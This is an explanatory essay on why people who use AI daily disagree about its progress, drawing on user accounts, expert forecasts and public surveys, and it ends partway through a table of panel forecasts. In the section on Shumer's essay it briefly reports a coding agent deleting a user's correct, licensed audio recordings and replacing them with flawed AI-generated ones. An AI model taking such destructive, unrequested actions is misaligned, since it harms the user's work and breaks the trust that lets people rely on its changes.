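# Why people who use AI every day disagree about how much its progress matters

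## What daily users of AI disagree about

Hundreds of millions of people use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft text, look things up, study and write programs. Even those who use AI every day disagree widely about how much its recent progress matters. Some expect it to remake most work within a few years, while others consider it a useful tool that gets too much publicity.

Two colleagues at a small software company could both describe their week with AI accurately and still disagree about how much its progress matters. One writes the company's newsletters and help pages. Several times a day, she asks a free chat assistant to tidy a paragraph or give the date of an event. Its paragraphs are smooth but rather flat, and its dates are sometimes wrong, so she checks them all. The other is a programmer who pays for agents, AI systems that use tools to work through many steps before returning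 a result, and he leaves them running for hours. Last week, one of them moved the company's billing code to a new database while he slept, and the code passed its tests. She calls the progress of AI modest, and he calls it the biggest event of his working life.

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that OpenAI's free voice mode got easy questions wrong while the company's most expensive coding agent could work coherently for an hour. Willison's explanation was that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which few of its users would guess.

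### Three questions in one

The question "How significant is AI progress?" combines three questions, about capability, rate of progress and consequences. Capability is what an AI system can do now, on a stated kind of task and at a stated rate of success. For example, "AI can do research" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the research and how often the result has to be right. The rate of progress is how fast capability is changing, which researchers often track by the length of task a model can complete, called its time horizon. Consequences are the effects that capability will have on work, science, the economy and society once people use it.

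Suppose the programmer shows the writer what his agent did overnight, and she accepts that agents usually complete such jobs. They now agree on what AI can do, at least for this kind of work, but they can still disagree about how fast it is improving. He remembers that a year ago an agent would have gone off track within minutes on the same job, and he expects progress to continue at that pace. Her assistant answers her questions about as well as it did last spring, and she doubts that AI will improve as quickly at other work as it has at programming.

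Suppose he then persuades her about the rate of progress too, and both expect agents that can do a month's programming unattended by the end of next year. He concludes that the company will need far fewer programmers. She thinks the company will look much the same in five years, because she has seen customers' lawyers take eighteen months to approve a new payment provider. They now disagree about the consequences of progress, and watching the agent work again would do little to settle that.

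Specialists disagree about similar things. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects spread gradually. That November members of both teams described their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. They agreed to a surprising degree about what AI would be able to do in the next few years. They thought it would soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests, but that in 2029 it might still botch booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

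The two groups disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the most powerful systems to need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. They also expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years.

Economists seem to disagree more about the consequences of AI progress than about its rate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) complain that discussions of the subject often merge "three distinct questions into one": how far capabilities will advance, what the economy will do if they advance, and which policies would be best. To separate the first two, they asked respondents, including 69 economists, for the odds of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by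 2030. They then asked for forecasts of economic growth and other outcomes under each scenario.

Economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much growth a given scenario for AI progress would bring. Karger and colleagues measured how much each disagreement contributed to the total variance in economists' forecasts of American growth in 2030. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

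The researcher Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a line that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The calculation by Karger and colleagues does not fully rule out this view. Each scenario combined reasoning and coding with robotics, so two people who both answered "rapid" may have pictured different machines, and the calculation would then count a disagreement about capability as one about consequences. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, though respondents' written reasons persuaded them that it happened little. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people with the most dramatic expectations. Their economists had all read the same descriptions of what AI could do in each scenario. The writer and the programmer have no shared description, so their disagreement may well start with what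 AI can do today.

### When the facts are agreed

The two colleagues could agree on all three questions and still disagree. Both might expect the company to employ half as many people in ten years and to sell better software at a lower price. Without either being wrong about the facts, he could think the better software and lower price are worth the lost jobs, while she could think they aren't because she cares more about what steady work does for the people who have it. The word "significant" can hide this kind of disagreement, since a person may use it for whatever changes the economy most or for whatever changes the things worth caring about.

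In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and members of the public made similar forecasts for the American economy, with medians of 2.5% and 2.4% for annual growth to 2030. Yet 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, against 13.7% of the economists, even though the economists expected it to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies. Different values are a natural explanation for this gap, but beliefs about cost and side effects could produce part of it, and the survey cannot fully separate the two.

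### What each colleague is using

The writer and the programmer both say "AI" but mean different products. Each product is built around a model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and then train further to be useful. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes this model from the system that a company builds around it. A chat assistant is a system that answers each typed or spoken question with one reply. In an agent, the surrounding software treats some of the model's output as instructions, for example to run a command or search a database. The software carries out these instructions and feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step, and the cycle repeats. The same model can be used in either product.

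Lin argues more broadly that some popular descriptions of AI understate it and others overstate it. People who call it "just autocomplete" are right about how developers train models, but they treat that fact as a full account of what the finished systems can do. Those who talk of emerging minds infer beliefs and desires from the systems' real competence at tasks. A person who holds either view can use AI daily without encountering much evidence against it.

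A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the label is temporary. Which model a person uses depends largely on their access tier (free, paid or professional), which also determines how long the model may work. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* describes a wider range of access, from free users up to insiders who test systems that the public can only read about. Some access depends on permission as well as money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

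Even a single model is hard to judge from a few encounters, because it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find equally easy or easier. This is partly because models are trained with verifiable rewards, which are signals that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, which was a frontier model at the time, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

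According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed product-development tasks about 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. A second assignment required them to reconcile a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. The right answer was reached by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those who had also received an introduction to using it. GPT-4 had handled the numbers but missed the hints, and many consultants accepted its answer.

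In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, compared the limits of the model's abilities to a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. The model can do any task inside the wall, but nobody can see where the wall runs. For example, it could write a sonnet but not a poem of exactly fifty words, which seems no harder. Mollick also disclosed that the team had searched for an assignment on which GPT-4 would be wrong but convincing, and had struggled to find one. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2023 and that professionals could fail to recognise one, but not how common they were. The limits of AI have also moved a long way since then.

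By December 2026, AI can do work at the highest level of mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the subject. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm every step. Anthropic's engineers have also used the company's newest models to complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. In February, however, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reported that leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. People already disagree about what the Riemann proof means for the future, and *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) mentions people who wonder whether superintelligence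 has begun.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert assessment is a judgement or forecast about AI by people who build, test or study it. Skill in one of these occupations does not carry over to all three questions. An engineer at an AI company may know precisely what a model can do but have no special insight into how hospitals buy software, and a labour economist may be in the reverse position. The programmer at lunch has good evidence about agents that write code but, like his colleague, has no expertise on the future of employment.

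To recruit experts for their survey, Karger and colleagues found economists through publications, conferences and university departments. They also sampled research and engineering staff at companies that develop or apply frontier models, and policy specialists at American think tanks and research institutions. They invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. The survey took eight hours on average, so those who completed it probably had an unusual interest in the subject. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers for experience and region made little difference to the results.

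More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated the members of its advisory panel. Many surveys also include superforecasters, people chosen for their record of unusually accurate forecasts, regardless of how much they know about AI.

Experts disagree however researchers choose them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty. In spring 2026, the same panel ranked AI's likely impact by 2040 against earlier technologies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 53% of the experts who had also answered the previous summer thought AI would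 most likely rank with electricity as a technology of the century. The others thought a higher or lower rank more likely. Expert opinion is therefore usually a range, and a person can disagree with one prominent expert and still be well within it.

### What good faith means

People disagree in good faith when each reports their experience honestly and would change their mind if given a reason. They don't have to know the same amount or be reasonable about everything. There is also bad faith. Companies that sell AI have an interest in exaggerating, and some people dismiss AI because they would hate for it to work. But the writer and the programmer have nothing to sell each other, and they would still disagree if every exaggerated advertisement were exposed.

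One example is the exchange over *AI 2027*, which grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Narayanan and Kapoor have also written that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI systems come to drive their own improvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI).

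The two colleagues could each say what evidence would change their mind. She might revise her view of what AI can do if an agent kept the help pages correct for three months without her, and he might revise his view of where AI is going if agents went a year without getting better at long jobs.

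## What users on each side report

Many people who use AI all day have published accounts of what it does for them and why they think others see it differently. These accounts are a good source of possible explanations for the disagreement, but they can't show which one is right, because each writer knows mainly their own tools and work.

### Karpathy's two groups

Andrej Karpathy was on the founding team of OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla. On 9 April 2026 he posted on X about what he called "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people who were unimpressed by AI had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and based their opinion on it. They laughed at its made-up facts and at videos of OpenAI's voice mode failing easy questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Karpathy agreed that the failures were real, but said they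 came from free or outdated models and revealed little about the agents that companies had released in 2026.

He did not think better tools would impress everyone, though. Someone could pay $200 a month for the best models and still notice little change, because the models had improved most at programming, mathematics and research. They had improved much less at search, writing and advice, partly because a machine can't easily check such work and partly because companies earn more from technical customers.

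People who paid for the best agents and used them professionally for technical work saw the improvement. They had watched agents finish programming jobs they would have expected to take days or weeks. So they took AI's capability, its rate of progress and its consequences for computer security far more seriously than people who knew only the free assistant. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking about different things, and that each was right about what it had seen. He is one of the professional users himself, and told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to agents.

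People who want to find out what AI can do can easily test the wrong product. As Willison noted, people expect the AI they can talk to will be the smartest one, but in April 2026 the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, so anyone who tried it was judging a model about two years behind.

Karpathy's two groups differ in both their tools and their tasks, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. One test would be for the programmer to lend the newsletter writer his subscription for a month. If her opinion of AI rose while she kept writing newsletters, her old tools would explain why it had been lower. If it stayed the same, the type of task would be the better explanation. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that something similar had already happened with OpenClaw, an agent that caused a sensation early in 2026. It may have been the first time that many people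 without technical training, who had known AI only as the ChatGPT website, used one of the latest agents. But those people had chosen to try it, so they may have been easier to impress than most.

Practice could also matter. A speaker in a discussion on Oxford University Press's blog said that many people try an AI tool once, get a poor result and conclude that it can't help them. The speaker thought users needed a lot of time to learn which questions bring reliable answers, and compared this to an earlier generation's willingness to tinker with cars.

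Axios' *The three realities of AI* discussed Karpathy's post and divided people into three camps. Power users run agents around the clock. Doubters know AI as a glitchy chatbot and don't use all it can do. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. If Axios is right about the resisters, a better model or demonstration would not win them over and might harden their opposition.

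Axios gave fairly weak evidence that resisters understand AI. It described protests, a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis legislator and an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. These show how strongly some people oppose AI or its data centres, but not how much they know about AI. A better example was a Meta engineer whose farewell to the technology industry spread widely online, since an engineer there presumably knew what the tools could do. The camps can also overlap. Someone who runs agents all day can still dread where they lead, and a skilled programmer can doubt AI because of the mistakes the best agents make.

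### "Something Big Is Happening"

Two months before Karpathy's post, Matt Shumer wrote an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", to tell people outside the second group what it was like to be in it. Shumer is chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant. The essay drew tens of millions of views on X, and Fortune published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

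Shumer wrote that his company no longer needed him for technical work. He would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app finished. The AI agent had also opened the app, clicked through it and changed what didn't work, and the result was "usually perfect" when he tested it. A couple of months earlier, he had still been guiding and correcting the AI as it worked. He compared people who doubted this to someone judging smartphones by a flip phone, because he thought they had mostly used old or free versions.

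Karpathy would probably have agreed with most of this. But Shumer also claimed that AI "gets better at everything simultaneously". He concluded that lawyers, accountants and doctors would soon go through what programmers had just experienced, and said the people building the systems expected this within one to five years. That conclusion is much weaker if Karpathy is right that progress has been uneven, because what agents do for a programmer is a poor guide to what they will soon do for a doctor. Shumer's main evidence from outside software was that the managing partner of a large law firm used AI for hours every day and found it significantly better every couple of months.

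The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, objected to Shumer's account of what AI could already do. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he complained that Shumer gave no data on how often agents build whole apps without errors. Shumer also cited the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but he didn't mention that a model's headline time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds only half the time, or that METR's tasks involve coding rather than work in general.

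Marcus contrasted Shumer's experience with that of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI. She found Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. While working on her app, Claude Code deleted correct recordings of English speech sounds, which she had permission to use, and replaced them with AI-generated versions that were all subtly wrong.

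Marcus still conceded that something had changed. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, said Shumer's essay matched his own experience, except that just describing what he wanted produced the right result only "sometimes". The friend thought this made agents more dangerous, because people stop checking work that usually looks right.

Marcus's friend and Shumer had noticed the same improvement but disagreed about how often agents succeeded. Three weeks later, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published relevant figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's tests included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that Shumer had recommended to readers, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. On these tasks, "sometimes" described its success better than "usually perfect".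 Developers have since replaced the models that both men were describing, so the figures don't show whose description would be more accurate today.

Other critics accepted more of Shumer's facts. Rajat Kumar, who uses AI tools every day, checked the essay claim by claim for *Something Big Is Being Sold*. He found almost no lies in it, but thought Shumer had misled readers by leaving out context. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing…* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier agreed that AI could do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

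Shumer had compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had no idea how much Covid was about to change their lives. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón concentrated on the consequences, replying that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. The newsletter writer, who watched lawyers spend eighteen months approving a payment provider, would probably agree. But Shumer had acknowledged that disruption would take time to spread through the economy and that regulated industries would hold out longer. He and Pavón seem to disagree mainly about how long institutions will delay the disruption, which nobody could learn from watching an agent build an app.

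### Close observers who were too cautious

Karpathy and Shumer both suggest that people would judge AI better if they watched it more closely. Cotra watches it about as closely as anyone, and within weeks of making a forecast she decided she had underestimated AI.

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The model with the longest time horizon METR had measured by then was Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer five hours. Time horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

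METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the old trend, that much improvement would have taken more than seven months. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, warned against taking the number literally. METR had few tasks that long, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would mean hardly any improvement, to 66 hours.

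She was more impressed by the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved at least some of the time. Outside METR's tests, agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). On 5 March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed a time horizon of more than 100 hours. She no longer believed her old forecast, although the latest estimate was still only half her median and so had not strictly refuted it.

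Cotra's mistake can't have come from using a free chatbot or ignoring the trend, because she started from the trend and adjusted upwards. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, made a larger error. He publicly estimated in the autumn that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. The proof arrived a month later, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on AI's effect on young mathematicians.

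These two cases don't show that experts usually underestimate AI, because striking surprises attract attention and some bold predictions may still turn out to be too high. Shumer, for example, cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

### Mathematicians who accept what AI can do

By autumn 2026, few mathematicians could dismiss AI as a glitchy chatbot. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, as Joseph Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics,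 but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark.

The medallists argued that mathematicians have valued solutions to famous problems because a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea. Others would then discuss the idea, simplify it and connect it to earlier work until it was clear enough for a student's textbook. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without understanding rising too. The medallists also worried that hurried announcements left no time to credit earlier work, and that AI's ideas would never become part of mathematics unless people were willing to develop them.

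In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that understanding is the goal of mathematics but doubted that AI would damage it. He wrote that mathematicians had changed their idea of understanding before, when they accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He expected them to adapt to AI's proofs in the same way, with many people sharing the work of interpreting them.

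In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that AI could produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no help. They found this extremely exciting for mathematical knowledge, but thought mathematicians would lose a great deal. They thought the outcome would depend on how the profession responded, and wanted universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less by who had proved something first.

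Matthew Baker expressed both attitudes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). He called AI "a fantastic tool" for himself at that stage in his career, and he had used it to prove theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. He still thought mathematicians urgently needed to protect parts of their field before AI destroyed those parts for good.

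Early-career mathematicians have more to lose. In October 2026, three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They asked respondents whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months". The probability had fallen for 69.9%, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), and risen for 9%, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026).

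Many of these people resemble Karpathy's second group, in that they had good tools and used them for the kind of work at which AI had improved most. Among those who described how they used AI, 54% had used it to prove specific results and 13% to generate complete proofs. About 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top tier of ChatGPT, according to DeepTech, often because they feared falling behind rather than because they liked it. More respondents disliked using AI for research (55%) than liked it (31%).

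Some of that unhappiness comes from fear for their jobs. About 76% expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and one respondent noted that a postdoctoral researcher costs $40,000 a year, while a professor could have $2,000 worth of AI instead. But job security alone would not satisfy many of them. More than half said they would rather leave the field than spend their careers digesting and explaining AI's proofs. When asked why they had chosen mathematics, respondents picked understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty more often than solving problems.

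The percentages may make these feelings look more common than they are. The three students first planned a small questionnaire in their own department as the basis for a letter about the problems AI was causing. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 95% to 90% would also count among the 69.9%.

Peter Scholze is a clearer example of Axios's third camp than the protesters. He was among the medallists who accepted in September that AI could solve major problems. He had also endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI by mathematicians. The Next Web quoted him as saying that he was thinking about mathematics without AI and generally avoided reading AI-written text. A more capable model would not obviously give him a reason to change these habits.

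### Explanations to test

The people who publish accounts like these are not typical users. Someone who finds AI moderately useful has little reason to write a long essay about it, and few people would share one. Experienced users may be self-selected too. Axios cited a finding by Anthropic that they attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may have made them better, but people whose work suited AI may also have been more likely to keep using it.

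Commercial interest is another problem. Shumer sells an AI product and invests in the industry, and Nguyen works for a company that builds frontier models. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to assume the claims are false. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu objected to sceptics who treat everyone who reports something good about AI as a self-interested liar. He said he had no particular financial interest in AI companies beyond ordinary index funds and some early investments, and had thought since 2015 that people underestimated AI's ability to replace workers.

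Even an honest and disinterested user has no comparison group. Shumer saw the app his agent built, but not what he would have built himself in the same week, or how long the same app would have taken him. Marcus cited a METR study in which some programmers believed AI had made them much more productive when it had slowed them down.

These accounts suggest six explanations for the disagreement, and more than one could be true. Some people may be using old or weak tools, in which case moving them to a frontier model should change their minds even if their work stays the same. The type of task may matter more. If so, a writer and a programmer with the same subscription should still reach different conclusions.

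Visible errors could also distort opinion. Anyone can recognize a wrong answer about a car wash, but it takes a programmer to recognize a well-restructured database. One silly answer may therefore lower people's opinion of a system by more than it lowers the system's usefulness. Users may also misjudge how much AI helps them personally. If so, their estimates of the time they save should be higher or lower than what researchers measure.

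The remaining two explanations are that people predict different consequences and that they hold different values. Either could divide people who agree about what AI can do. The young mathematicians pay $200 a month for a tool they dislike, which is a reason to expect that values explain some of the disagreement.

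## Surveys and forecasts of experts and the public

Surveys include people who would never publish an essay about AI, so they give a better idea of how common each opinion is than published essays do. But most surveys cover whether AI will do good or harm, and few cover how much it can do.

### Hope, worry and dismissal

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. It also found that 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally, and that 47% of experts and 11% of the public felt more excited than concerned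 about it.

Pew recruits its public panel from residential addresses across the country, but there is no list of AI experts to recruit from. It instead invited authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, so a sample with more women would probably have been less optimistic. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

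In the same surveys, neither the public nor the experts were consistently more likely to expect AI to replace people. Overall, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The public was also more likely to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The answers about jobs therefore don't support the conclusion that the public thinks less of AI's abilities than experts do.

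Americans were still more pessimistic than optimistic about AI when Pew surveyed them again in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of 5,119 adults expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% expected equally positive and negative effects. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% thought too slowly.

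AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives similar results from a poll of 2,140 adults in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. The rise from Pew's 2% to 8% is probably not a trend, because about a fifth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed.

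People can answer that AI is developing "too fast" for quite different reasons. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries about losing his job and can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Someone else might answer "too fast" because companies keep releasing products that don't work properly. The poll's 64% includes both people, although one expects AI to be good enough to replace him and the other is unimpressed by it.

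A Swedish survey came closer to telling such people apart, because it asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, good and bad. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited randomly chosen adults to take part, and about a quarter of them (1,026) replied between June and October 2024. Most respondents (82.6%) expected major medical breakthroughs, the most common prediction. Far fewer expected a major rise in unemployment (40.9%) or a major improvement in living standards (40.3%).

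The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, and found three groups. Optimists (46.7% of the sample) expected medical breakthroughs, and usually better living standards, but few harms. Ambivalents (42.2%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but around 70% of them also expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy. Sceptics (11.2%) expected few benefits or harms. Only a third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and 8% expected mass unemployment.

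Most of the Swedes who worried about AI expected it to have large effects, and only a small minority dismissed it altogether. People who said they knew a lot about AI had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but were not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalents. If these self-ratings were accurate, people who knew more about AI expected it to have larger effects, but were not clearly more positive about those effects.

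### Opinion among people who use AI more

Karpathy and Shumer thought people who used the best AI for serious work would come to see how much it matters. General surveys can't test this well, because they rarely record which model someone uses. But they can show whether groups that use AI more have a higher opinion of it.

By February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use them and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

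| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 17% | 39% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% | 21% |

In other comparisons from the same survey, however, the groups that used chatbots more were also more optimistic. Adults with high incomes used chatbots more than those with low incomes (66% against 41%) and were more likely to expect a positive effect on society (23% against 14%). Asian Americans used them most of all, at 70%, and were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected a positive effect (30%) than a negative one (24%).

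None of these figures measure how using AI affects a person's opinion. Young people may be more pessimistic because they have whole careers ahead of them, and the heaviest users among them could still be the most optimistic. Wealthier people may be more hopeful because they have more savings to fall back on if AI takes their jobs.

The survey does show that many people find AI useful without expecting it to be good for society. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, which is roughly six in ten of those who use them, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since just 16% of adults expected AI to be good for society, more than one adult in ten must have found chatbots helpful without expecting society to benefit. The young mathematicians who paid for a tool they disliked were an extreme example of this.

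People who had heard a lot about AI were more certain about its effect on society than people who had heard only a little, but they were almost as worried. Among those who had heard a lot, 20% expected a positive effect, 39% expected a negative one, and 8% weren't sure. Among those who had heard only a little, the figures were 13%, 41% and 16%.

Americans who use generative AI and those who don't gave broadly similar answers when asked how often it makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said it made mistakes at least sometimes. When the researchers controlled for familiarity, concern, excitement and perceived usefulness, they again found no statistically significant effect of use.

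That adjustment could hide an indirect effect. If using AI persuades people that it is useful, and people who find it useful report fewer mistakes, then holding perceived usefulness constant removes part of the effect of using AI. But the unadjusted answers were also similar, so any indirect effect was probably small or cancelled out by something else.

Attitudes toward AI were much more closely related to the answers. People who were very or extremely concerned about AI had 4.55 times the odds of saying it often made mistakes, compared with people who weren't concerned. Those who found it very or extremely useful had about a quarter of the odds of saying so, compared with those who found it useless. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the attitude or the perception of mistakes came first. Someone may worry about AI after seeing its mistakes, or notice mistakes because they already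 worry.

Kelley and colleagues also found that, compared with people who weren't at all familiar with AI, those who called themselves very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of saying it often made mistakes and 2.34 times the odds of trusting its results. Both can be true because a person who knows where a tool goes wrong can trust it with everything else. The newsletter writer and the programmer could agree that AI makes mistakes every day and still disagree about whether those mistakes are a reason to avoid it or just something to check.

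Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans short scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed in one of 12 ways. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in the chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of problems that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect and use data. People can apparently become good at using AI without learning much about how companies make it.

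### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Yes-or-no questions about the future can produce strange results. In the Swedish survey, more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every type of job as well as a person (28.4%). Respondents may have thought a superintelligence could still be worse than a person at some jobs, such as plumbing, or the two questions may have put them in different moods. Forecasters try to avoid this problem by defining an event, setting a date and asking for a probability, so that everyone can later check whether the event happened.

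The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts for forecasts about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry workers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year among the most accurate 2% of entrants in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their record is in geopolitics, so they are useful for comparing the experts with careful forecasters who aren't necessarily AI specialists.

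In April and May 2026, the panel forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans. The scale measures only the size of an impact, so people who expect a catastrophe and people who expect a golden age could both choose level 10.

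Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average. Someone who thought levels 7 and 8 equally likely, for example, would count as 7.5. The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the institute could compare the same people's answers over time. It published these results with others from the same wave.

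| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of impact by 2040, forecast in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
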